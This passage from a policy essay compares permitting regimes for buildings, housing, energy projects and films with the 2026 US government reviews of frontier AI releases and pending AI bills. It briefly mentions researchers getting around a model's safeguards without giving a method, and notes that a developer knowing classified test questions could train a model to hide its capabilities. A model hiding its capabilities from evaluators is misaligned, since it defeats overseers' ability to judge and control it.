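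The regulator's experience at the planning stage supports this. It advises councils on fire safety before they grant planning permission, and it objected to 57% of applications in 2022 but only 17% in 2024. Most early objections concerned tall blocks with a single staircase. New national guidance then set a stricter but clearer standard of at least two staircases for these tall blocks, which an architect can check by counting. The regulator also attributes part of the fall in objections to developers thinking about fire earlier in the design.

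### More approvals in 2026

In August 2025 the regulator set up a central unit with its own inspectors and engineers to handle new buildings. Within a year the unit's approval rate had risen from 39% to 91% and its median approval time had fallen from 43 weeks to 22, according to Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026). Parliament had not relaxed the building standards, but the regulator had published more guidance with the industry and started meeting applicants, whereas earlier teams had exchanged letters with them for weeks.

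The overall results look less impressive when invalid applications are counted. The table uses figures for May to August 2026 from FIS (2026), a trade body for interior fit-out firms. The last column is calculated with invalid and withdrawn applications included among those closed.

| Type of work | Decisions | Approval rate | Invalid or withdrawn | Approved, as a share of all closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
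| New buildings | 45 | 91% | 15 | 68% |
| Replacing cladding and similar repairs | 110 | 85% | 19 | 72% |
| Work inside existing blocks | 166 | 77% | 257 | 30% |
| NHS buildings | 19 | 84% | 9 | 57% |
| All | 340 | 82% | 300 | 44% |

Most of the invalid applications were for work inside existing blocks, where small landlords and flat owners are less likely to have specialist advisers. The government has consulted on lighter rules for some of this work.

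In the 12 weeks to November 1, the overall approval rate reached 92%, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026). The regulator approved 40 of 42 new buildings, in a median of 20 weeks, still well over the 12-week limit. BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026) counted 1,687 applications still in progress. At the recent pace of about 400 decisions every 12 weeks, those would take nearly a year to decide, or less if many turn out to be invalid.

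A 95% approval rate for new buildings could mean that developers have learned what to submit, that reviewers have become better at judging it, or that the regulator now fears being blamed for delays more than for mistakes. There is good evidence for the first two. The regulator says well-prepared applications move about 50% faster, and it now employs the experts it used to borrow. But the pressure on the regulator has changed too. Construction Enquirer's *BSR turns the tide as approvals outpace new home applications* (2026) reports that the regulator set itself a minimum approval rate of 65% for repairs to existing buildings. That is an odd target for a safety regulator, because the right approval rate depends on how many applications are safe. It may also push reviewers to approve, since a missed target, like a missed drug-review deadline, is easier to see than a bad approval.

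The regulator has also moved from the Health and Safety Executive to a new body answerable to the housing ministry, which is responsible for the target of 1.5 million homes. Ministers say the law protects the regulator's independence. In October 2025 Roe told the Lords committee that it was "not a hard-stop regulator" and that its aim was to enable safe construction. Hackitt had said that Gateway 2 was meant to be a "hard stop".

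The Building Safety Regulator's *Building Control Approval application data* (2025) shows that it often granted "approval with requirements", which lets construction begin while the developer settles some remaining details. This is sensible for details that don't affect safety, and it answers the complaint that the regime demanded too much too early. It carries the same risk as accelerated drug approval if nobody checks that the developer supplies the missing details, or if the regulator becomes reluctant to stop a half-built tower.

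No new building approved at Gateway 2 has yet reached Gateway 3, though nearly 25,000 homes are under construction. When the first buildings get there, the regulator will be inspecting finished blocks with buyers waiting to move in, and refusing them will be much more expensive than when they were only plans. The regulator plans to publish figures on enforcement. If it also publishes the faults found at Gateway 3 by date of Gateway 2 approval, outsiders could check whether buildings approved in late 2026 have more faults than those approved a year earlier.

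## Appeals by applicants and by objectors

How much blame a reviewer expects for a mistake depends partly on who can challenge the decision. Refusing is riskier for the authority if the applicant can appeal, and approving is riskier if a neighbour or campaign group can sue. If only applicants can appeal, the authority will therefore tend to approve more applications over time, whereas reviews will tend to get longer if only objectors can sue.

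Massachusetts's Comprehensive Permit Law of 1969 and California's Housing Accountability Act of 1982 mainly help applicants who want to build housing. Objectors rely on the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which require agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it.

| | Massachusetts housing law | California housing act | CEQA | NEPA |
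|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can challenge | Builders of subsidised housing | Developers, people eligible to live there, housing groups | Almost anyone who objected before approval | People whom the project would harm, and groups representing them |
| Who decides | A state committee, then courts | State courts | State courts | Federal courts |
| Main test | Was the refusal reasonable, given regional housing need? | Can the city prove serious harm to health or safety? | Did the agency follow the review rules, with enough evidence? | Was the agency's review unreasonable or unlawful? |
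| Speed | Hearing within 20 days, decision within 30 days of its end | No fixed date for a ruling | Usually 30 or 35 days to sue, no fixed date for a ruling | Up to six years to sue in most cases, no fixed date for a ruling |
| What the winner gets | The permit | An order to comply, with fines for ignoring it | Approval set aside until the review is corrected | A new review, sometimes with the approval cancelled |

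### Housing appeals in Massachusetts

Many Massachusetts suburbs kept out cheaper housing by requiring large lots or banning apartment buildings. The 1969 *Massachusetts Comprehensive Permit Law* lets a builder of subsidised housing file one application with the town's zoning board instead of a separate one with each local office. If the board refuses, or attaches conditions that would make the project lose money, the builder can appeal to the state's Housing Appeals Committee. If the town doesn't carry out the committee's order within 30 days, the order counts as the town's decision.

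The committee can't approve a building that falls below the safety standards of the agency financing it. It also can't overrule a town where more than 10% of homes are already subsidised. Elsewhere the town has to show that a local concern, such as fire safety or open space, outweighs the region's need for housing. Putting this burden on the town was a large change, because courts normally presume zoning decisions are valid.

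Krefetz (2001), in *The Impact and Evolution of the Massachusetts Comprehensive Permit and Zoning Appeals*, counted 94 cases in which the committee overruled the town and 18 in which it upheld the town's decision. Builders won 84% of the cases the committee decided, although many others ended in settlements. In nine of the 18 cases that towns won, the committee found a health, safety or planning problem serious enough to outweigh the need for housing.

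By October 1999, builders had used the law to complete more than 21,000 homes. According to CHAPA (2025), a housing group that supports the law, the total had passed 70,000 by January 2025, with over 36,000 reserved for people on low or moderate incomes. Some of these homes would probably have been built anyway, but few suburbs had allowed such housing before. Goetz and Wang found in interviews for *Overriding Exclusion* that local officials still resent the law as an intrusion. In 2010, 58% of the state's voters rejected a proposal to repeal it.

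### Decisions that nobody appeals

The right to appeal also changed how towns treated applicants who never used it. Krefetz found that zoning boards refused more than 40% of applications in the 1970s but only 20% in the 1990s, though the statute had not changed. Fisher (2008), in *Reviewing Chapter 40B*, examined 404 projects proposed around Boston between 1999 and 2005. The boards approved 81% of them, and developers accepted the conditions without appealing in 83% of those cases. The committee had to decide only 11 of the 50 appeals against conditions that had ended by 2008.

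Suppose a project is worth $3 million to a developer if approved in full, and an appeal costs $600,000 in legal fees and delay. With an 84% chance of winning, appealing is worth about $1.9 million, so the developer will reject any local offer worth less. If developers won only 30% of appeals, appealing would be worth $300,000, and the town could impose conditions that left the developer with little more than that. The town might approve the project without an appeal in either case, but the terms would be very different.

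Speed matters as much as the chance of winning. If the appeal were slow and cost $1.5 million, the developer with an 84% chance would accept any settlement worth more than about $1 million. The law's drafters expected the whole process, including an appeal, to take about four months, but it took ten on average in the law's early years. In Fisher's later sample, the town's decision alone took ten months.

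Winning an appeal didn't guarantee that a project would be built either. By September 2008, developers had building permits for 75% of the approved projects that had not gone to appeal, but for only about half of those approved after an appeal. The housing slump and neighbours' lawsuits against approvals explain some of the unbuilt projects. Objectors sued over at least 12% of all applications.

Towns have also learned to use the law's exemptions. The Town of Weymouth's *Chapter 40B Applications*, a guide for residents, explains that some exemptions let a board refuse a project without the risk of being overturned. Besides the 10% rule, a town can claim that subsidised housing already covers 1.5% of its land, which may require measuring hundreds of plots. The Massachusetts Housing Appeals Committee has noted that disputes over such claims have usually prevented the speedy hearings its rules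 call for. Braintree made the 1.5% claim when it refused a 70-unit apartment building and eight townhouses, and a court rejected the claim in 2025, according to Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Zoning* (2025).

### California's builder's remedy

California's Housing Accountability Act has no special appeals body, so a rejected developer has to go to court. If a project meets the city's written standards, the city can refuse it or reduce its density only by showing that the project would cause serious harm to health or safety that can't feasibly be avoided. The California Department of Housing and Community Development's *Housing Accountability Act* (2026) explains that a city has 30 days to identify any standard the project breaks, or 60 days if the project has more than 150 homes. If the city doesn't do so in time, the project counts as meeting them all.

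In 1990 the legislature added a penalty known as the builder's remedy. Every city must adopt a housing plan that satisfies state law, and a city without one can't use its zoning rules to refuse a project that includes enough affordable homes. But the California Senate Committee on Housing's *Housing Accountability Act* (2024) found no record of any home built directly through the remedy in more than thirty years. The law was unclear about which local standards still applied, and developers were reluctant to sue cities they would need to work with again.

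One developer finally tested the builder's remedy in La Cañada Flintridge, a wealthy suburb of Los Angeles, with a proposal for 80 homes. In May 2023 the city decided that the project did not qualify. A judge ruled against the city in March 2024, and the city appealed. The act requires a city that appeals to post a bond protecting the project, and in February 2025 the judge set the bond at $14 million. The city dropped its appeal within a week, according to *Consistent interpretation of the Builder's Remedy* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

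The city approved the project late in 2025, about two and a half years after first turning it away. The developer was still raising money the following year, according to The Real Deal's *Builders get their remedy, and some cities tweak their defenses*. In its *Order Denying Motions to Enforce the Writ and Judgment* (2025), the Los Angeles Superior Court refused to award damages over the city's failure to post the bond.

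The threat has already affected other cities. In Santa Monica, a developer proposed about 4,500 homes, then used the proposal as leverage to get better terms for a smaller set of projects. In Saratoga, city staff advised accepting 64 homes from a developer who had proposed 231. The remedy may work mainly through such bargains, in which case the number of homes built under it would be a poor measure of its effect. The remedy also gives cities a reason to adopt proper plans, and 90.2% had done so by January 2026, according to CP&DR (2026), a planning news service. The state's fines and lawsuits must have contributed too.

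A city can also avoid an appeal by never issuing a refusal. A 2024 California law partly addresses this by allowing a city's failure to make a final decision to count as disapproval. In July 2026 an appeals court held that this remedy does not override the state's coastal protection law, according to Best Best & Krieger's *Court of Appeal Confirms Builder’s Remedy Must Comply with Certified Local Coastal*. An appeal also can't help an applicant if the appeal body must apply the same condition the applicant couldn't meet, as planning inspectors did under England's wind rule.

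### How often objectors sue

Estimates of environmental litigation vary widely because researchers count different things. Ruple and Race found in 2020 that objectors had challenged only about one in 450 federal decisions covered by NEPA, but most of those decisions were minor and needed little study. Bennon and Wilson found in 2023 that about 28% of large energy and transport projects that needed a full environmental impact statement faced a lawsuit before construction, as did nearly two-thirds of the solar projects.

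Agencies usually win in court. The Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for faster permitting, studied 387 NEPA cases that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, but the average case ended 4.2 years after the agency published its review. The project itself may be delayed for less time than that, because a developer can often build during the lawsuit if lenders are willing to take the risk.

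A 2016 study for an environmental foundation counted about 195 CEQA lawsuits a year and estimated that fewer than 1% of projects needing review ended up in court. Jennifer Hernandez, a lawyer who represents developers, found that the suits filed in 2020 challenged about 48,000 homes, nearly half the number California builds in a year. Both findings can be right, since objectors have more reason to sue over a large apartment project than over a new footpath. Challengers have won around half of the CEQA appeals that led to published rulings, but judges tend to publish the difficult cases.

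Agencies respond to the threat of lawsuits by studying every project more thoroughly, which may delay projects more than the lawsuits do. Take 100 large projects where objectors sue over 28 and win a fifth of the suits. If each defeat adds three years, the defeats add about 17 project-years of delay. If each unsuccessful suit also delays its project by a year, the total rises to 39. Six months of defensive study on all 100 projects would add 50. The agency may still prefer the extra study, because the developer pays for the delay and a defeat in court would embarrass the agency's lawyers.

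### What objectors have exposed

Agencies can break the law too, and no federal inspector checks whether an environmental review was honest. Congress and the California legislature left most enforcement of environmental review laws to people willing to sue, such as the plaintiffs in the Calvert Cliffs reactor case. In 2010 a California appeals court found that the city of Richmond had approved changes to a Chevron refinery without making clear whether the refinery would process heavier crude oil, which could pollute more. In 2024 another found that Lake County had approved a large resort and housing development without properly disclosing how it could increase wildfire risk.

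An 80% win rate for agencies also means that about one in five of the decisions that reached appeal was unlawful in some respect. Some errors were surely minor, and losing a suit doesn't prove that a project is harmful. But an error can also leave a danger undisclosed, and then the neighbours of a refinery, for example, can't bargain over it.

Objectors can also win too late. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that the US Army Corps of Engineers should have prepared a full impact statement before letting the Dakota Access oil pipeline cross under a reservoir. The pipeline had been carrying oil since 2017, and an appeals court let it keep operating while the Corps did the study.

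### The 2025 limits on environmental lawsuits

In May 2025 the Supreme Court made NEPA suits much harder to win. Federal regulators had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin after writing an impact statement of about 3,600 pages. An appeals court threw out the approval because the regulators had not fully considered the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The justices reversed that ruling 8–0 (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). They held that the regulators did not have to study projects separate in time or place from the railway, and that judges should give agencies substantial deference. The decision came almost three and a half years after the approval.

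The ruling also affects what a successful objector gets. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* says the justices recognised that a judge who finds a review faulty doesn't always have to cancel the approval while the agency corrects it. Marotta's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* observes that more projects will therefore probably go ahead despite errors. That protects developers from losing years over a minor omission, but gives agencies less reason to be thorough the first time.

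Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that a "1970 legislative acorn" had grown into a "judicial oak", meaning that court rulings had gradually expanded the law. Critics at Balls and Strikes, a legal commentary site, saw the decision as inconsistent with the Court's instruction a year earlier that judges should not defer to agencies on what statutes mean. The two positions are easier to reconcile than the critics suggest, because deciding how much detail a study needs is different from interpreting a law. Together, though, the two rulings leave environmental objectors worse off than many other challengers.

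A month later California exempted many urban housing projects from CEQA. Sites can generally cover up to 20 acres, according to Loeb & Loeb's *2025 California Housing Legislative Update* (2026). The exemption removes the need for an environmental report and most of an objector's grounds for suing. Holland & Knight's *California's 2026 Housing Laws* (2025) explains that a later amendment gives cities 30 days to decide after they have finished consulting Native American tribes and the deadline for identifying breaches of local standards has passed. The state's housing department says developers have already used this exemption and a law allowing taller buildings near transit to advance thousands of homes, according to PBS News' *Almost nowhere in California is building enough housing. Here's why*. These homes have only been approved or proposed, so it is too early to say how many the exemption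 will add.

### What wind projects lost while courts decided

On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop issuing permits, leases and loans for wind farms until they completed a review. The order set no end date. It also affected some projects on private land, because a wind farm may need federal permission to fill a wetland or build where turbines could kill eagles. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia sued in May. On December 8, a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the halt, finding that the agencies had given no reasoned explanation for it beyond the president's instruction.

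The halt had lasted 322 days. The ruling required agencies to consider applications again but did not grant any permits or compensate developers for the wait. In July 2025, during the halt, Congress changed the tax credits for wind and solar power so that projects had to start construction by July 4, 2026, or be running by the end of 2027, to qualify. A developer waiting for a federal permit therefore lost about five of the twelve months available to start building.

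Courts acted much faster for developers whose projects were already partly built. In August 2025 the government stopped work on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm near Rhode Island that was about 80% complete. Its owners told a judge that the delay was costing more than $2 million a day, and the judge let work resume after a month. On December 22 the government suspended five offshore projects, including Revolution Wind, on national security grounds. By early February 2026, judges had allowed all five to continue.

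To get an urgent order, a developer usually has to show serious harm that money can't repair later. A developer with idle ships and a half-finished wind farm can show this more easily than one whose application is still pending. Urgent orders therefore tend to favour firms that already have approval over those still waiting for it.

In July 2025, the Interior Department adopted a quieter way to slow projects, requiring senior political appointees to review dozens of types of decisions on wind and solar farms. Federal law lets an applicant sue over unreasonable delay but doesn't define how long is unreasonable, and an applicant who wins usually gets only an order for the agency to decide. If the agency then refuses the permit, the applicant has to bring a second case.

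### The rules for film censors

American courts have imposed their strictest limits on permit schemes that control speech. In the early 1960s Maryland required cinemas to get a licence from a board of censors before showing a film. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed one without submitting it and received a $25 fine, although the state admitted that the board would have licensed the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

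The justices held that Maryland could review films in advance only with three safeguards. The censor must prove that the law allows the state to ban the film. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either issue a licence or go to court to stop the showing. The court must then reach a final decision promptly. The justices cited as a model a New York procedure for obscene books, in which a trial could begin within a day and the judge had to rule within two days of its end.

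They gave two reasons for being so strict. A censor's job is to censor, so he is likely to care less about free expression than a judge would, and a cinema owner may not have enough money at stake in one film to justify a long lawsuit. In an earlier Maryland case, a film had waited four months for a first ruling and six for final approval. Without the safeguards, the board could have kept a film off the screen by making an appeal cost more than the film would earn. Maryland rewrote its law and went on licensing films until 1981.

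These rules would be dangerous if applied in full to reactors or medicines. A judge can watch the disputed film in two hours, but the evidence about a new drug comes from trials that the company runs and pays for. If the FDA had to prove a drug dangerous within two weeks, a company could benefit from never having looked for side effects. A wrongly licensed film also does limited damage before a court stops it, whereas thalidomide's victims were injured for life. The constitution protects speech in a way that it doesn't protect drug sales, which could affect court review in AI bills if judges treat a model's code or output as speech.

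The time limits are easier to transfer than the burden of proof. A licensing law could still make applicants for a hazardous activity provide the safety evidence, while requiring the authority to decide by a fixed date and give reasons for any refusal. To get more time, the authority would have to ask a judge and explain what it still had to find out. Frances Kelsey could have met that test in 1961 by pointing to the reports of nerve damage, but an office that was only waiting for a minister's approval would have had much more trouble.

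## The US government's reviews of frontier models in 2026

In the summer of 2026, US officials restricted three of the most capable AI models for roughly two to three weeks, although no statute required a licence to release one. They issued an export control order for two and made a request for the third. In August they finished rules for reviewing future models but did not publish them.

### The June executive order

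In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and withheld it from the public. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's capabilities and the White House was preparing to vet new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to early testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Particle.news' *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand* reports that CAISI planned to test versions with their safeguards removed, and that OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar agreements.

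President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom it and officials would choose together. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

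The order also states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) observed that this ruled out an FDA for AI, but that the classified benchmark supplied much of what such an agency would need.

### The export order against Anthropic

Ten days later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a model of the same class that the company had released to the public with extra safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, according to GovCon Wire, so it switched off both models for everyone.

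The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. PBS reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House, but Anthropic said officials had not specified their security concerns. A senior official blamed the company's response to the problem in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests a different motive, because the administration had been feuding with Anthropic over the military use of its models. The security flaw and the feud were both real, and it is hard to tell how much each mattered without the government's technical findings.

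On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved organisations, roughly 100 according to Quartz (2026). Fortune (2026) reported the next day that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

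In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government, according to DW. The company listed four commitments, including more access for government evaluators before release. These promises resemble post-approval conditions in drug review. They concern the company's future conduct, so outsiders can't tell from them whether anyone had fixed the flaw in Fable 5.

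### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26, but at the government's request it gave the model to 20 partners instead. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Gold's CNN report, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Tom's Hardware cited sources who said Lutnick had warned Altman by phone not to release the model publicly without prior approval.

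The public launch came on July 9, 13 days late. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House had cleared it after technical tests and talks with OpenAI. But in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the administration had given any approval and said OpenAI didn't need one.

Lutnick, by contrast, had written that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The two statements can be reconciled for Anthropic, because the export order legally required a licence. They are harder to reconcile for OpenAI if Lutnick made the phone call the sources described.

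### Gold Eagle

The June order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. The administration launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). In its announcement, the White House (2026) described a system for receiving, ranking and patching vulnerabilities, and did not mention any power over who may use an AI model.

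Three days later, CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would decide which partners got early access to new models. Until then, Anthropic had itself chosen the partners for Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that both partner lists now needed government approval. A White House official replied that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies."

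CNBC relied on unnamed sources, and the other outlets mostly repeated its report, so they don't confirm it independently. The report is still plausible, because the June order gives officials a part in choosing trusted partners, though in a different section from the one on the clearinghouse. Officials had also just vetted the customers for GPT-5.6. It is less certain that Gold Eagle itself chooses the partners, or that a company could not overrule it.

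### An unpublished framework and two later agreements

Officials finished the framework on August 1, as the order required. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. White House staff took companies through it on August 4. That day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details.

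Reports differ on who had seen the framework by then. Constantin wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while Semafor reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. Both may be right if the final version differed from the draft. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. It had not done so by mid-October.

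The White House and several leading developers released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in October. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left important questions open. On December 6, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. If they can choose and replace their auditors freely, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as England's private building inspectors had.

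### Criteria, deadlines and appeals

The table compares the executive order with the two restrictions.

| | Executive order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary participation | Export controls | A request |
| Criteria | Classified tests of hacking ability | None published | None published |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days of government access before partners get the model | None announced | None announced |
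| Written decision | None required for a release | Order of June 12 and letter of June 30 | None published |
| Appeal | The order creates no enforceable rights | Mostly within the Commerce Department | No formal decision to appeal against |

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners, although news reports often describe it as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the model may then stay with those partners. A developer could hand over a model on June 1, give it to partners on July 1 and still be waiting for a signal about the public launch in September, without anyone exceeding the 30 days. The order also has no default rule for what happens if the government doesn't respond. Formally it doesn't need one, because a developer may release the model whenever it likes, but a developer that believes it needs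 the government's agreement could wait indefinitely.

The lack of an appeal matters most for export orders, because they are binding. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law the bureau applies, exempts these orders from most ordinary court review. A company can still appeal to a senior official in the same department or bring a constitutional claim, but either could take longer than the 18 days Anthropic waited.

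It also isn't clear who is in charge. The NSA decides which models are covered, and two White House offices asked OpenAI to wait. The order gave Commerce only a consulting role in the framework, but Commerce imposed the one binding restriction. So a developer could satisfy the NSA's reviewers and still receive an export order from Commerce.

### Is this licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that no single step created a licensing regime. But he argues that together the steps amount to one, because the government now sets the standards for models, decides who gets them early and influences when the public does. Commerce shut down a competitor's models two weeks before OpenAI agreed to limit its own. Conner argues that the export order implicitly threatens every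 later developer, so the framework is voluntary in name only.

Some on the right agree. A former Trump adviser wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had really set up an involuntary preapproval regime, and that the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved it.

The threat of an export order can make a request to delay a launch hard to refuse. Suppose a developer loses 1 unit for each day it waits to launch, or 13 for a 13-day wait. An 18-day export order would also cut off existing customers, so suppose the developer would lose 5 units a day, or 90 in total. It does better by waiting if it thinks the chance that refusing would bring such an order is above about 14%. Officials would then never have to issue an order, and could truthfully say that every company had cooperated voluntarily.

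But fear may not be the whole explanation. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman later called the review "a very productive process" on CNBC, though he has reason to be polite, since OpenAI will need officials' goodwill again. Both restrictions also predate the framework. They show that the government is able and willing to stop a release, but not how it has used the framework since August.

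"Licensing in fact" seems a fair description of what happened in June and early July. Whether it still applies depends on what would happen to a developer that released a covered model after officials asked it to wait, and no developer is known to have tried this.

Conner also worries that a president could abuse this power and secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back one company's release while letting a competitor's go ahead. Conner wants Congress to require public disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model, but does not oppose all restrictions and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

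Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI makes a narrower argument in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He writes that even if the restriction on Fable was justified, the government seemed to have been caught by surprise and used powers that nobody had designed for AI, with "no due process for the affected company". An emergency can justify acting before the company is heard, as with a recall of contaminated food. The company would then need to know what officials had found and have a prompt chance to respond to an independent reviewer. Bills now before Congress would replace or limit this improvised process.

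### The case for a voluntary, confidential process

The administration argues that burdensome regulation would stifle American AI, and that it can protect national security by working with companies instead. A voluntary process can start quickly and change as models do. It also has no statute under which requirements could pile up, as they did for nuclear reactors. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026), Kristian Stout preferred voluntary review to mandatory licensing, but warned that the review could still become a gatekeeping system that favours incumbents.

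The delays were short compared with those in housing or reactor licensing, but they were still a disadvantage in a market where products become outdated within months. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one benchmark. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting American models put the country's lead in AI at risk.

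There are good reasons to keep some of the process secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to hide what it can do, and a list of the abilities officials fear most would interest attackers. Companies also hand over valuable unreleased models and need to know that competitors won't learn about them. But these reasons apply mainly to the tests and results, and much less to general rules such as who may apply, how long each step takes and who decides. The White House declined to comment when Axios reported that it would keep the framework private.

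### Who gains from the secrecy

Large developers know more about the review process than their competitors do. Smaller and open-source companies were mostly left out of the August briefings, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A new company also can't read the threshold, so it can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government, as the newsletter hightechir points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. OpenAI can send staff who have been through a review, but a start-up might have to hire lawyers just to learn that the framework doesn't apply to it. Investors may also hesitate to fund a model if nobody can tell them what its release will require.

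Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, may be better off than this suggests. The framework would exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Nvidia, whose chief executive favours open models, also had staff at the August meetings. But a small developer can't safely rely on an exemption it hasn't read, particularly if it doesn't know what counts as lower-cost. The exemption could also let a dangerous model through, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

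Publishing the framework would reduce this advantage but not remove it. Los Angeles publishes its housing rules, but developers there still have to negotiate whenever officials have discretion to refuse.

### Strict reviews or nominal ones

All three restricted models eventually reached their users, which could have happened under either strict or nominal review. Government testers may have found serious flaws that the companies then fixed, or they may have found little and the restrictions may have ended because customers and political allies complained. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what changed in each model between its first government test and its release, and neither the companies nor the government has published a full account.

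For the period since August, the public doesn't know how many models developers have submitted, how many the NSA has designated as covered, or whether any developer has dropped or weakened a model because it expected trouble. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is also unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That could matter to allied countries that do their own testing.

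A strict review could also miss important dangers. The order calls for tests of hacking ability, but not of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or might act against its developer's instructions. CAISI or the companies may test for these separately. But a model could do well on the classified benchmark and still be dangerous in ways the benchmark doesn't measure, and the public might take the government's involvement as a sign that the model is safe.

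## What the frontier AI bills provide

Only one of the main frontier AI bills would forbid developers to release a model until the government approves it. The others either allow release unless an official intervenes or require only that the developer cooperate with testers. Each bill still has clauses that could block nearly every advanced model, and clauses that could make the safety checks ineffective.

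Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616; U.S. Senate, 2024) about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it died without a vote. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, 2026. *H.R. 9925 (119th) Congressional Activities* (PolicySoup, 2026) lists it as a bipartisan bill in committee. Two months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Both 2026 bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027, though their sponsors could introduce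 them again.

| | S. 5616 | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed before release | A test by the developer and a notice to the government | A public report on the model, and registration for large developers | Federal approval |
| Grounds for stopping a model | Weapons or hacking risks that the developer has not reduced enough | Imminent catastrophic risk | Superintelligence, or breach of rules that a new department would write |
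| Clock | 90 days from acceptance of the notice | Orders last up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No end date for the pause in the sponsors' summary |
| If the government does nothing | Release is lawful | Release is lawful | The pause continues |
| Appeal | Second review, or appeal to the Commerce Secretary | Hearing, then a federal court | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Capacity | $50 million and up to 50 specially hired staff | Private verifiers, with fees that cover only registration | A new cabinet department |
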